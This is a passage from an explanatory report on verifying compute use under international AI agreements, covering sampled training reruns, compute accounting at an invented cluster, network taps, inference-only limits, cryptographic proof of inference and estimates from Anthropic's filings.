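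Sampling works well for checking a compute total. If a fraction *f* of the segments is false and the inspector reruns *k* segments chosen at random, the chance of finding at least one false segment is 1 − (1 − *f*)ᵏ. If 5% of segments are false, 60 reruns have about a 95% chance of finding one. If 0.1% are false, the chance is only about 6%. A developer could hide a small change to the training data in so few segments, but omitting that few would barely change the FLOP total.

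Rerunning a sample of segments takes a moderate amount of compute, even for a large run. If Meta had divided the training of Llama 3.1 405B into 10,000 segments, rerunning 60 of them would take about 185,000 H100-hours, or nearly eight days on 1,000 chips. Storage would be more demanding. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues put one copy of a model that size at 810 gigabytes, so 10,000 copies would take about 8 petabytes, before counting the other data needed to resume training.

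The main difficulty is ruling out false transcripts that would pass inspection. Baker and colleagues require that running the declared work produce the claimed results, and that producing such a declaration without doing the work be infeasible. Reruns test the first requirement directly. For the second, Shavit would require every run to start from random values that the inspector can reproduce, so that a transcript cannot begin partway through training. Baker and colleagues add that a run's checkpoints should improve in the pattern that scaling laws predict. They also favour low-compute tests on every segment, alongside compute-intensive reruns of a few. Shavit leaves finding a provably secure method as an open problem, and researchers have since broken some of the earlier methods.

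Reinforcement learning is also harder to check because the model generates its own training data during the run, so the developer cannot commit to a fixed dataset beforehand. Such a commitment would make a false transcript harder to construct.

### What later prototypes have shown

Two training runs with the same setup normally diverge. Computers round after each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different result. Shavit's scheme allows for small differences of this kind, but this also leaves some room for false records.

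Recent prototypes remove the drift. Donaghy and colleagues, at the company Gensyn, fixed the order of every calculation while training a model with 1.6 billion parameters on 400 billion tokens. This made training about five times slower than with standard optimised software, but anyone can repeat a single step on an ordinary computer and get exactly the same bits, even on a different make of chip. *ReplayAudit* (2026) applies exact replay to fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model. It reproduced all 2,100 tested steps on models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, with almost no change in accuracy.

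Exact replay adds much less overhead if the inspector uses the same kind of chip as the developer. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues report an overhead of 1.6% to 8.2% for a 7-billion-parameter model on eight H100s. A trusted cluster could therefore avoid most of Gensyn's slowdown by matching the developer's hardware, although exact replay still has high overhead for some ways of dividing a larger model among chips.

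*SciCheck* (2026) describes a way to select training segments for inspection while reducing checkpoint storage. The developer commits to its checkpoints at the end of each epoch (one pass through the training data). A random number generated only after this commitment determines which segments the inspector will rerun, so the developer cannot prepare only those segments. The developer can then delete the checkpoints that aren't needed for the rerun. Developers of large language models may pass through most of their data only once, so they would have to commit more often to save space.

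If a developer still refuses to load its model into a shared cluster, Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose using a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method that shows a statement is true without revealing the data behind it. The developer would rerun the chosen step on its own chips and prove that the result matches its earlier commitments. Network equipment would record traffic between machines, so the inspector would not rely only on the developer's files. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that the scheme would add 2% to 10% to the cost of training a model like Llama 3.1 405B, and that a working prototype would take about 36 months. Baker and colleagues had reported an estimate that existing zero-knowledge methods would cost about 500,000 times as much as ordinary training.

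These are design estimates, and the proposal does not yet cover mixture-of-experts models, reinforcement learning or training across several sites. The replay experiments are also much smaller than the runs that thresholds target, since their largest model has 14 billion parameters and Llama 3.1 has 405 billion. Even at full scale, rerunning segments would test only the runs in the developer's records. Finding an unrecorded run requires an account of what all the developer's chips were doing.

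## How can all of a declared capacity be accounted for?

An inspector can look for unrecorded work by adding up everything the operator can show its chips did, and comparing the total with what they could have done. This is compute accounting, and it comes down to one subtraction:

unaccounted compute = capacity − verified workloads − verified idle time

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes a scheme in which a data centre keeps a register of its chips' activities and lets the inspector check the entries. The operator then argues that the unaccounted chip-hours are too few for a violation. Some chip-hours will always be unaccounted for, because machines fail and logs go missing, so the inspector has to judge how large a training run could fit into them.

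### One month at an invented cluster

Suppose an operator declares 20,000 H100s and an inspector counts that many. Over 30 days they provide 14.4 million chip-hours, and the operator's declaration covers all of them:

| Use | Declared (million chip-hours) | Verified (million chip-hours) |
|---|---|---|
| One training run of 10²⁵ FLOP | 6.9 | 6.9 |
| Serving customers | 4.3 | 4.3 |
| Research experiments | 1.6 | 0.8 |
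| Idle or under repair | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Total | 14.4 | 13.6 |

The declared uses add up to the full capacity, but the operator has lost the logs for half of its experiments. That leaves 0.8 million chip-hours, or 5.6% of capacity, unaccounted for. At 40% utilisation, those chip-hours could supply about 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is too little for a hidden run of 10²⁵ FLOP.

It would fit if the same gap recurred for nine months, or if the owner had ten such clusters and could link them. The inspector therefore has to add up the gaps across months and sites. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that an operator could spread one run over several data centres, so inspectors may have to monitor sites with as few as 5,000 chips.

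A claim that chips were idle also needs evidence. Power readings help, since a busy chip draws much more power than an idle one. Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* describes a stricter check. The inspector's device fills the chips' memory with random data, then requests random pieces of it under a tight deadline. If the data fills all the memory, there is no room for a model. Filling the working memory of a few hundred chips would take tens of minutes, and filling their disks would take hours. This would not interrupt any work if the chips are idle, but nobody has yet shown that such a check can tell one server's memory from its neighbour's.

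### Repeated operations

In the earlier example of repeated calculations, the operator declared 10²⁵ FLOP but the chips performed 1.5 × 10²⁵. If the same was true of the invented run, its 6.9 million chip-hours correspond to 40% utilisation when the inspector counts only the arithmetic the model requires, and 60% when the inspector counts everything the chips did. An inspector who measured the chips' activity and subtracted the declared total would find 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP unexplained, even though the operator was honest.

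Accepting the explanation without checking it would be a worse mistake. If the run had repeated nothing, chips working at the same speed would have finished it in 4.6 million chip-hours. That would have left the other 2.3 million free for something else, almost three times the gap in the table.

The inspector can tell these cases apart by rerunning a sample of the training with the declared software, counting the operations and timing them. Keeping the balance in chip-hours avoids the false alarm, but the inspector still needs to know how quickly the declared work should have run. Baker and colleagues list estimating the best achievable utilisation for a given workload and cluster, and the power draw that goes with it, as an open research problem. Cankaya suggests that the inspector also simulate how busy the declared work would have kept the chips and check the result against the tokens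 or training updates they produced.

### From a chip count to a verdict

Verifying the 4.3 million chip-hours of customer service is awkward, because the evidence consists of private conversations and a secret model. Cankaya, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposes a way to do it between two rival states that both have excellent hackers. The proposal is a working draft that invites corrections. For a single customer's request, the check would go like this:

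1. Inspectors count the chips, guard the building and divide the chips into groups of perhaps a few hundred. They make sure that each group can communicate with the outside only through a monitored link.
2. The customer's question enters through that link and the model's answer leaves through it. A network tap, a device that copies passing data, calculates a hash of each batch of traffic without interpreting the contents.
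3. The hashes travel over an optical fibre that splits, so both sides receive them. The operator recalculates them from its own copy of the traffic, to confirm that the tap is sending nothing else. It stores the traffic and writes a manifest declaring what each range of hashes contains.
4. Later, the inspector picks some of the hashes at random. The operator has to bring the matching data into a sealed auditing facility on its own premises.
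5. The facility holds three sets of computers: one that the operator trusts, one that the inspector trusts and one that a third party trusts. Each set checks the data against the hashes and the manifest, then runs the declared model again on the same question.
6. Each set also checks the work against the rules, for example whether the model was on an approved list. If all three agree, the facility releases a short result, which may be only the list of hashes it checked.

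If the operator cannot produce data that match a hash, it fails the check outright. A rerun that gives a different answer could mean a false declaration or a technical fault, so the two sides investigate. If the three sets of computers disagree, the facility releases nothing and the two sides also investigate.

In this design, the two sides only have to inspect simple optical parts, such as splitters made of fused glass fibres, and don't need any digital chip that both trust. Cankaya avoids shared electronics because nuclear arms-control researchers spent three decades trying to build electronic systems that rival states could both trust, and succeeded only with extremely simple circuits.

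Network taps are common in other industries. Deutsche Börse, for example, used 60 devices to copy and timestamp traffic on its Frankfurt exchange. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* adapts the idea to AI data centres by using processors that are not mutually trusted to check each hash. Cankaya says this arrangement still needs engineering tests and attempts by independent teams to break it.

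Training is harder to record than inference because the chips in a training run exchange huge amounts of data with one another. Either the monitored group has to contain the whole run, or the taps have to handle much faster links.

The reruns also have to reproduce the original rounding. For inference, Cankaya would have the operator record the chip type, the exact parameters, the software versions, how the work was divided among chips and how many requests the chips processed together. Only the number of requests changes from moment to moment. A commenter on the LessWrong forum version of *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute* objects that demanding this of every job on a fleet would slow honest work as much as forbidden work and would push serious projects onto unmonitored chips. The replay prototypes described earlier don't settle this objection, because none covered a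 whole fleet.

### How many records to open

The sampling formula for training segments also applies to the records of a whole data centre. If a fraction *f* of them is false and the inspector opens *n* at random, the chance of finding at least one false record is:

P = 1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ

Cankaya calculates the following values:

| Records opened | Chance of detection if 1% are false | Chance of detection if 0.1% are false |
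|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 10% |
| 300 | 95% | 26% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 63% |
| 3,000 | nearly 100% | 95% |

The formula does not include the size of the fleet, so 300 samples give the same assurance about a million records as about a billion. This makes sampling well suited to large data centres. Repeating the sampling also raises the chance of detection. If an operator falsified 0.1% of its records every month, an inspector sampling 300 records a month would have only a 26% chance of catching it in any one month, but a 97% chance over a year.

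These probabilities hold only if the inspector chooses records at random, after the operator has committed to them, and the operator cannot predict the choice. Each check must also reliably identify a false record. If checks identified only half of the false records sampled, 300 samples would detect a 1% rate of falsification 78% of the time instead of 95%.

The records should also represent equal amounts of compute, because otherwise 1% of the records might cover half of the compute. If each record at the invented cluster covered one chip-hour, 1% of the records would cover 144,000 chip-hours, or about 2 × 10²³ FLOP. If records vary in size, the inspector should draw chip-hours at random and open the records that contain them.

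Sampling also cannot find work that left no record, so the inspector still has to compare the register's total with the chips' capacity.

Accidental faults limit how many samples are useful. If faults cause one genuine record in 10,000 to fail, 300 samples will produce at least one false alarm about 3% of the time, and 3,000 samples about 26% of the time. Cankaya points out that an agreement would collapse if inspectors treated every bug as cheating, but that a cheater could blame technical faults if inspectors never suspected cheating. He proposes that the parties test the system for typical faults beforehand and agree on how to investigate a failed check.

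### Six sources of evidence

Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification that states could build. They consider the layers largely independent and think a full version of any one of them could verify compliance by itself.

| Layer | What it observes | What both sides must trust | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chips | The code, models and data that a chip uses | The chip's designer and manufacturer, and the secrecy of its keys | Some features are on sale, but protection against a hostile state is unsolved |
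| Network taps | Data passing between chips | Taps that both have vetted, and a secure cluster for analysis | Some versions could fit existing chips, while the strongest need new hardware beside them |
| Analogue sensors | Power use and other physical signals | The sensors, and a secure cluster for reruns | Meters exist, but methods for matching readings to workloads need research |
| Whistleblower programmes | What staff know | The reporting channel and its protection of staff | Ready now, with uncertain effectiveness |
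| Interviews | What staff say when asked | The interviewers, to keep to agreed subjects | Ready now, with uncertain effectiveness |
| National intelligence | Communications, computer systems and human sources | Nothing jointly, though third parties cannot easily check the findings | In use now, with uncertain effectiveness |

On-chip reporting could eventually leave the smallest margin of error, because it records the computation itself. Some current AI chips support confidential computing, which protects code and data while the chip is using them. The chip can also prove to someone elsewhere that nobody has tampered with its code, according to the page for *AViD Workshop 2026*, a meeting on verifiable AI development. But the proof depends on a secret key stored in the chip, which an owner with a state's resources might extract.

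Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (FlexHEGs) are an attempt to build hardware that rival states could rely on. *FlexHEG Interim Report 2024* (2024) proposes adding open-source, tamper-resistant mechanisms to AI chips so that the parties to an agreement could jointly set, and later update, the rules a chip follows. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes a secure processor placed next to the AI chip. The processor could save snapshots of the chip's memory for comparison with the declared workload, or control which other chips the AI chip communicates with. If someone tried to open the enclosure, it might destroy the chip. The same paper estimates that one version could be designed and tested in less than two years, then fitted to existing chips.

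Cankaya disagrees with that direction of research. He urges the field to put very little effort into processors that two rival states can both trust, because it is so hard to prove that a complex chip has no hidden flaw. His own design shifts the problem from verifying the chip to securing its surroundings, since it requires guards, sealed rooms and confidence that no data leave by another route.

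The sensors are easier to install but much less informative. As described earlier, power readings alone can miss a large amount of undeclared work. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests that temporary access to the operator's code would help, because inspectors could record the readings that known workloads produce and compare later readings with them. Baker and colleagues pair the sensors with reruns, so that the reruns test whether the declared jobs are real and the sensors test whether those jobs explain all the activity.

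Staff can reveal things that no device on a known cluster would detect, such as the existence of another site or an instruction to falsify the register. Whether they do depends on how many people know and how loyal they are. Baker and colleagues expect that states could get some assurance from the three personnel-based layers with little preparation. They think a determined state could probably circumvent the technical layers until research on them has advanced substantially.

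### Checking only for inference

If the concern is a forbidden training run, an inspector might avoid most of this accounting by verifying that the chips can run models but not train them. The most direct way to ensure this would be to build one model's parameters permanently into a chip. MIRI's *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* describes this as possible in theory but unlikely to meet the industry's needs, because developers change their models too often.

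Limiting communication between groups of chips would be more practical. Text takes up little data, whereas chips training a large model together must keep exchanging updates to its parameters. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* gives the example of 128 chips with fast links to one another and a very slow link to everything else. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?*, a post on the Alignment Forum, proposes replacing connections of about 400 gigabytes per second between server racks with ones of about 100 megabytes per second. Network taps could then enforce a limit as low as 100 kilobytes per second, which is still enough for text.

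For example, sending the 810 gigabytes of parameters in Llama 3.1 405B once would take about two seconds over the fast connection, more than two hours at 100 megabytes per second and 94 days at 100 kilobytes per second. The 128 chips could still train a smaller model among themselves, but in a month at 40% utilisation they would perform only about 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP.

The post also considers wiping the chips' memory every few minutes, which would erase a partly trained model before the operator could copy it elsewhere, and recomputing the chips' output so precisely that almost no hidden data could leave with it. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* argues that any one such measure, at full strength, would probably make training with current algorithms infeasible. The post's author guesses that developers would need at least a year to find a way around it, unless AI greatly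 sped up their research. But at full strength, a reliable wipe would have to erase more than 99.99% of the memory on a rack, and the author is unsure whether it can.

Even a perfect inference-only check would miss much of the computation that goes into a new model. In the earlier example of reinforcement learning, where the model generated ten answers for each one it trained on, more than three quarters of the computation was inference. An operator could generate the answers on chips certified as inference-only and train the model on a much smaller number of ordinary chips.

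Inspectors could require that the chips run only approved models. This would stop the reinforcement learning in the example, because each update produces a new model that has not been approved. But an approved model can still write synthetic data for training its successor, and on the chips this looks much like serving customers. Cankaya regards the use of an approved model for a forbidden purpose as the hardest violation to detect. An inference-only check gives no lasting protection if the operator could expel the inspectors and reconnect its chips. The check is most useful alongside an account of the operator's other chips and some way to see what the approved models are producing.

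### The cost of cryptographic proof

An inspector who accepts a list of approved models needs to know which model produced a given answer. In November 2026, Anthropic released FlashProve, a research prototype that proves this without revealing the model's parameters. The provider first publishes a commitment, which works like a fingerprint of the parameters, and later attaches a zero-knowledge proof to an answer. Anyone with the commitment, the question and the answer can check the proof on an ordinary processor. According to Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026), one use Anthropic suggests is supporting regulators who allow only approved models.

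Anthropic tested FlashProve on Llama 4 Maverick, a mixture-of-experts model with 400 billion parameters, about 17 billion of which are active for each token. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026), one H100 could prove about 110 tokens per second. The proof for a 1,024-token request was about 19 megabytes and took 17 to 21 seconds to check.

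Generating the proofs took about 72 times as much GPU time as running the model with vLLM, a widely used program for serving models, and about 94 times as much at the heaviest load. The comparison is with processing a prompt, according to Ticong's *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You*. Chips usually process a prompt faster than they generate an answer of the same length, so the multiple might be lower for services that mainly generate long answers.

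FlashProve is much faster than earlier systems. Infobae reports that one of them, VerInf, took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens with the same model, while FlashProve would take about nine seconds.

Proving a request takes 70 to 95 times as much compute as running the model, so an operator could not prove every request but could easily prove a random sample. One H100 would need about 47 minutes to prove 300 requests of 1,024 tokens. Proving one request in 10,000 would add less than 1% to the compute needed to process them all. Cankaya reached a similar conclusion earlier using zkLLM, a slower system tested on a smaller model. In his calculation, a fleet of 200,000 chips answers 17 billion requests a day and 100 more chips generate proofs. A day without a failed proof would then show, with 95% confidence, that fewer than 0.028% of requests broke the rules.

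FlashProve is not ready for this use. Infobae reports that it handles at most 1,024 tokens at a time, far fewer than many real conversations contain, and works only with mixture-of-experts models. It also proves the output of a version of the model that uses whole-number arithmetic and selects words without randomness, while commercial services generally use floating-point numbers and often some randomness. According to Ticong, Anthropic's researchers compared 192 ordinary answers with the whole-number version, and none matched its preferred token at every position. An operator would therefore have to serve the whole-number version or accept a looser test with less assurance.

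The security guarantees have limits too. Anthropic's team used Lean, a program for checking mathematical proofs, to prove the properties of the protocol and of a slow reference verifier. The proofs don't cover the fast verifier, although Help Net Security reports that the two verifiers agreed on every test. Anthropic does not promise that its paper, the Lean protocol and the running code all match, so somebody still has to compare them by hand.

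Faster methods are more likely to miss a false answer. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which the operator commits to a record of the calculations inside the model, then reveals randomly chosen parts. On models including the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, this cut the time needed from minutes to milliseconds.

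None of these proofs shows what else the chips were doing, so an operator could correctly prove every sampled answer and still have unaccounted capacity. The proofs can verify the customer-service entry in the register, but finding unaccounted capacity still requires the subtraction.

### Totals or individual workloads?

Researchers disagree about how much detail an inspector needs. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's list of things to verify includes total compute and how it is divided between training and inference. Cankaya expects that such totals and ratios won't be enough to guard against covert development or deployment. He wants evidence that can identify every forward pass, each time a model processes an input. Inspectors could then check for almost any violation, including kinds the parties had not thought of when they installed the equipment. He asks readers whether this tries to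 do too much.

Much of the disagreement is about which rules the inspector has to enforce. Total compute can be enough to enforce a limit on large training runs. The invented cluster had room for only 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP of hidden work, so the inspector could rule out an undeclared run of 10²⁵ FLOP there that month without learning what the missing experiments were. Enforcing a list of approved models or a ban on certain uses requires evidence about individual workloads, because a cluster running a forbidden model can have the same total as one running a permitted model.

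A training-to-inference ratio only partly accounts for declared capacity, because inference can also support training. Suppose two operators each report that 30% of their chip-hours went to inference. One used a model to answer customers' questions, and the other used the same model to write training data for its successor. Both reports are true and the activity on the chips may look alike, but only the first operator used that capacity for a deployment need. To tell them apart, an inspector would need to know who requested the work or where the output went.

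Collecting so much detail is risky even if inspectors see very little of it. Baker and colleagues warn that verification without adequate restraint could expose sensitive information, hinder innovation and concentrate power. They propose limiting it to large-scale compute and using methods that protect confidentiality. Cankaya's design helps protect confidentiality because the operator keeps the detailed records and opens only a small sample. For a check of declared deployment needs, that sample could be smaller still if the operator labelled each workload as customer service, internal use or development, and the inspector tested only whether the labels were true.

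## How much compute does a stated deployment need?

Labels on an operator's workloads, if an inspector could trust them, would show how much compute the operator's customers used. A proportionality test also requires an estimate of how much compute the service needs. In the earlier example, the inspectors accepted the translation company's statement that its service occupies 2,000 chips at its daily peak. They could have calculated the figure from the number of tokens the service handles and the size of its model.

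### The calculation

Running a model takes about 2 FLOP per active parameter for each token, so the number of chips needed for average demand is:

chips = tokens per second × 2 × active parameters ÷ (peak FLOP/s per chip × utilisation)

The operator then multiplies the result by the ratio of peak to average demand to cover the busiest hours, and adds spare chips in case some fail.

Suppose a service handles 10¹⁵ tokens a month. Its model has 10¹¹ active parameters, and each chip has a peak of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, about that of an H100. Peak demand is twice the average, and the operator keeps 5% extra chips as spares.

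| Step | At 30% utilisation | At 10% utilisation |
|---|---|---|
| Average tokens per second | 386 million | 386 million |
| Arithmetic required | 7.7 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s | 7.7 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s |
| Chips for average demand | 260,000 | 770,000 |
| Chips for peak demand | 510,000 | 1.54 million |
| Chips including spares | 540,000 | 1.62 million |

The last figure is close to OpenAI's entire compute capacity, which Epoch AI estimated at about 1.7 million H100-equivalents based on the power capacity of the company's data centres.

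The utilisation figure has to be measured while the chips are serving peak demand. If the operator averages it over the whole day, the quiet hours lower it, and doubling the compute estimate to cover peak demand then accounts for those hours twice.

### Why utilisation varies

A chip that generates text spends much of its time waiting for data. An H100 reads about 3.35 × 10¹² bytes per second from its memory, so it must perform roughly 300 FLOP per byte to keep its arithmetic units busy. To generate one token for one customer, the chip must read every active parameter. Each 16-bit parameter takes up 2 bytes and is used for 2 FLOP. The chip therefore performs only one FLOP per byte, and its utilisation is about 0.3%.

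Operators raise utilisation by processing many customers' requests together in a batch. The chip reads each parameter once and uses it for the whole batch. By the same arithmetic, 30 simultaneous requests allow at most 10% utilisation and 90 allow at most 30%. Mixture-of-experts models need larger batches, because different requests use different sub-networks and the chips have to read them all.

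Long conversations make large batches harder to run. For each conversation, the chips store a key-value cache, which holds intermediate results for all the earlier tokens. In Llama 3.1 405B, the cache takes about half a megabyte per token at 16 bits. Sixteen H100s have 1,280 gigabytes of memory, and the model's parameters occupy 810 of them. The remaining 470 gigabytes can hold about 900 conversations of 1,000 tokens each, but only nine of 100,000 tokens. With nine requests in a batch, the formula gives a maximum utilisation of about 3%. Newer models often store the cache more compactly, but conversation length still limits batch size.

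This formula also omits attention, which roughly doubles the FLOP per token in a model like Llama 3.1 405B once a conversation reaches 100,000 tokens.

The number of chips a deployment needs also depends on response speed. An operator can answer faster by using smaller batches or by splitting the model among more chips, so that each chip reads fewer parameters. Both usually lower utilisation, because smaller batches reuse each parameter less and chips that share a model spend more time exchanging results. Two companies could therefore offer the same model to the same number of customers and really need very different numbers of chips, because one promises faster answers.

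The compute needed also depends on the kind of token. Chips can process all the tokens in a prompt at once, as they would a large batch, but they normally generate an answer one token at a time. Operators can also save the results of processing a prompt and reuse them when the same text comes back, such as when a coding program sends the same files at every step. Reused tokens may still count towards the monthly total, but they require little new arithmetic. If 80% of the invented service's tokens were reused, serving average demand at 30% utilisation would take about 51,000 chips instead of 260,000.

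### What a factor of three does to the test

A regulator that has to assume a utilisation figure can set it too high or too low. Suppose it assumes 30% for the invented service and approves 50% more chips than the calculated peak requires, or about 770,000. An honest operator that reaches only 10%, because its customers have long conversations and expect fast answers, would need twice that many.

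If the regulator instead accepts a claimed utilisation of 10% from an operator that really reaches 30%, it approves about a million chips that the service doesn't need. At 40% utilisation, those chips could perform 10²⁶ FLOP of training, the threshold in California's law, in under three days.

Errors in the other inputs multiply this one. If the token count, the number of active parameters and the utilisation are each off by a factor of 1.5 in the operator's favour, the calculated need is about 3.4 times too high. A test based on assumed values can therefore detect only very large surpluses. It would probably detect the surplus at the translation company, which had five times as many chips as its service used at the daily peak, but it could not reliably detect one at an operator with twice as many chips as it needs.

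### Measuring throughput

An inspector can avoid assuming a utilisation figure by measuring how many tokens each chip handles per second. In the invented service, a chip handles 1,500 tokens per second at 30% utilisation and 500 at 10%. The calculation then becomes:

chips = tokens per second at peak ÷ tokens per second per chip

The inspector would load the declared model onto a small group of the operator's chips, send it a random sample of real requests, and count the tokens it processes while meeting the promised response speed. This would replace three inputs (active parameters, peak speed and utilisation) with one measurement. The sealed auditing facility in Cankaya's design could keep the model and the conversations confidential. Running the same requests through widely used software such as vLLM would show whether the operator's software is unusually slow.

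These measurements would need regular updates. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in November 2026 that capacity for agentic inference, in which models work through long tasks in many steps, grew 4.6-fold in a year, while compute capacity, measured by 8-bit peak speed, grew 2.6-fold. Agentic capacity per unit of peak speed therefore rose about 1.8-fold. An inspector who converted new chips into H100-equivalents by peak speed alone and then applied last year's throughput could overestimate how many chips the service needs.

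Software and models also change. Google's cost per response in AI Mode, the chatbot-like part of its search engine, fell to its lowest level since launch even though Google was using more powerful models, according to The Decoder's *Google CEO Pichai says Gemini's next leap depends on building "much larger base models"* (2026). Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, also told investors that the smaller Gemini Flash models were in strong demand because of their balance of performance and cost.

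Throughput tests can't show which model a service needs. If the operator of the invented service switched to a model with a tenth as many active parameters, it would need about a tenth as many chips at the same utilisation. Only some customers would notice worse answers. The inspector can confirm that the operator uses the larger model, but would have to judge the quality of the service to say whether a smaller one would be good enough.

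### Counting the tokens

Google's published figures give a sense of how large real services are. The company was processing 3.2 quadrillion (3.2 × 10¹⁵) tokens a month in May 2026, up from 9.7 trillion two years earlier, according to The New Indian Express' *Google to spend $190 billion on AI infrastructure as demand outpaces supply*. Spider's Web's *Google pokazał swoją potęgę. "Nigdy nie sądziłem, że powiem biliard"* (2026) puts traffic from outside developers, who reach Google's models through programming interfaces (APIs), at about 19 billion tokens a minute. That is roughly a quarter of the total. By October, API traffic had reached nearly 32 billion tokens a minute, according to Rijo's *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (2026). At that rate, the APIs alone handle about 1.4 × 10¹⁵ tokens in 30 days, somewhat more than the invented service.

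An outsider can't usefully estimate the number of chips from these totals without knowing the size of the models. If every token in Google's May total went through a model with 10¹¹ active parameters at 10% utilisation, meeting average demand would take about 2.5 million chips as fast as an H100. With 10¹⁰ active parameters and 30% utilisation, it would take about 82,000. The totals also don't separate prompts from answers or reused tokens from new ones.

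An inspector with access to the operator would start with its token logs. For each request, these should record the model, the length of the prompt and answer, any reused tokens and the time. The times show the ratio of peak to average demand. The inspector could use the network taps described earlier to check whether the logs match the traffic entering and leaving the building.

Billing records can confirm part of the token count because customers keep their own copies. Many of Anthropic's customers pay per token, but individual users can instead pay a fixed monthly subscription, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books*. Subscription bills don't show how many tokens subscribers used, and free users receive no bills. The largest customers may be the easiest to check. Google said in May that more than 375 customers had each processed over a trillion tokens in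 the previous 12 months, and an inspector could ask a random sample of them to confirm their totals.

User numbers are a much weaker guide. In the year to May 2026, the Gemini app grew from about 400 million monthly users to more than 900 million, while Google's monthly tokens rose almost sevenfold from 480 trillion. The token figure also includes Google's use of its models in search and the access it sells to developers, so the two figures don't cover the same products, but they show that assuming a fixed number of tokens per user would be misleading.

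Revenue can mislead even more. Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was 14 times as high as a year earlier, while its cost of serving customers was only about 2.3 times as high, according to Tom's Hardware. An inspector who assumed that this cost had grown as fast as revenue would have overestimated it by a factor of about six. Price changes add to the problem. Lower prices and contractual discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue growth between the second and third quarters by about $600 million, according to *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026).

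Electricity readings can help confirm how many chips are running and when they are busiest. They are less useful for estimating tokens, for the same reason that they are a poor guide to FLOP. They would work best alongside a throughput test, in which the inspector could measure the energy used per token and compare it with the site's total consumption.

### Anthropic's accounts

Anthropic's preparations for selling shares to the public have produced unusually detailed evidence about how a leading developer divides its compute spending. The company filed Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) with the US Securities and Exchange Commission on 26 October and an amended version a week later. Tom's Hardware compared the first filing's half-year figures, mentioned earlier, with those for 2025:

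| | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Compute and infrastructure | $2.33 billion | $8.95 billion |
| Serving paying customers | $1.02 billion | $2.38 billion |
| Free access, at most (estimate) | $0.12 billion | $0.64 billion |
| Training, research and internal use, at least (estimate) | $1.20 billion | $5.93 billion |
| Paying customers' share, at most | 44% | 27% |

The outlet estimates that Anthropic's spending on training, research and internal use grew about fivefold in a year, twice as fast as the cost of serving paying customers. Anthropic does not report these figures.

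Training accounts for an unknown part of this spending, which also includes internal inference. Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to Anthropic's codebase in September 2026, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1*. That work is also inference, so the share of spending on all inference must be higher than the share spent on serving paying customers.

The amended filing added third-quarter results. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure that quarter, more than in the whole first half, according to Epoch AI's Josh You in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* that the company attributed its operating loss for the quarter partly to $5.0 billion of compute under short-term commitments.

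### Why spending shares are not FLOP shares

Anthropic says that compute bought under short-term commitments costs "significantly more" than comparable compute under its multi-year contracts. The $5.0 billion it spent on short-term compute was apparently about half of its compute spending for the quarter. If short-term compute cost twice as much per unit, that half would have bought only a third of the capacity. If Anthropic used the short-term compute mostly for customers, they would account for a larger share of its compute spending than of its chip time. If it used that compute mostly for research, they would account for a smaller share.

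Anthropic also uses chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD, which may differ in how much compute they provide per dollar. The filing gives no breakdown by chip type. It also doesn't show how the company divides the cost of its shared pool between customers and research, so an outsider can't tell whether the company assigns the cost of chips that sit idle between peaks to customers or to research.

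Even if every chip-hour cost the same, spending would not be proportional to FLOP, because utilisation differs between kinds of work. Suppose serving customers took 27% of the chip-hours and ran at 10% utilisation, while everything else ran at 40%. Serving would then account for only about 8% of the FLOP, or about 22% if it ran at 30% utilisation.

Checking a limit on training FLOP requires counting FLOP, but a test of whether an operator has too many chips should use chip-hours, because a chip serving customers at low utilisation is still occupied. To convert Anthropic's accounts into chip-hours, an auditor would need the price and type of each block of capacity and the company's usage records.

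### Other developers

There is less evidence about other companies. Epoch AI has enough data to separate compute spending on research and development from other compute spending at only three notable companies: Anthropic and the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (September 2026) estimates how much compute five leading developers use for research, training and inference. Such estimates can show that a declaration is implausible, but they often depend on the developers' own disclosures, as the estimate of OpenAI's capacity does.

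OpenAI's audited accounts for 2025 reached the public through the press. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, from the newsletter capefearadvisors, gives revenue of $13.07 billion and costs of $34 billion, close to half of which went to Microsoft. Microsoft is OpenAI's largest supplier of compute, so the payment is some evidence of who provided the chips, but it doesn't show how much of the chips' time went to serving customers.

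OpenAI's arrangement with Microsoft also shows why an inspector must match each service with the chips that run it. Microsoft sells access to OpenAI's models and serves some of that demand from its own compute. OpenAI shared in the revenue until the companies renegotiated their contract in April 2026, according to Epoch AI. If both companies counted Microsoft's customers towards their deployment needs, the same tokens would be used to justify two sets of chips. Companies should therefore state where each service runs when they declare their needs, and inspectors should compare the declarations of companies that share customers.

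### How much capacity can customers justify?

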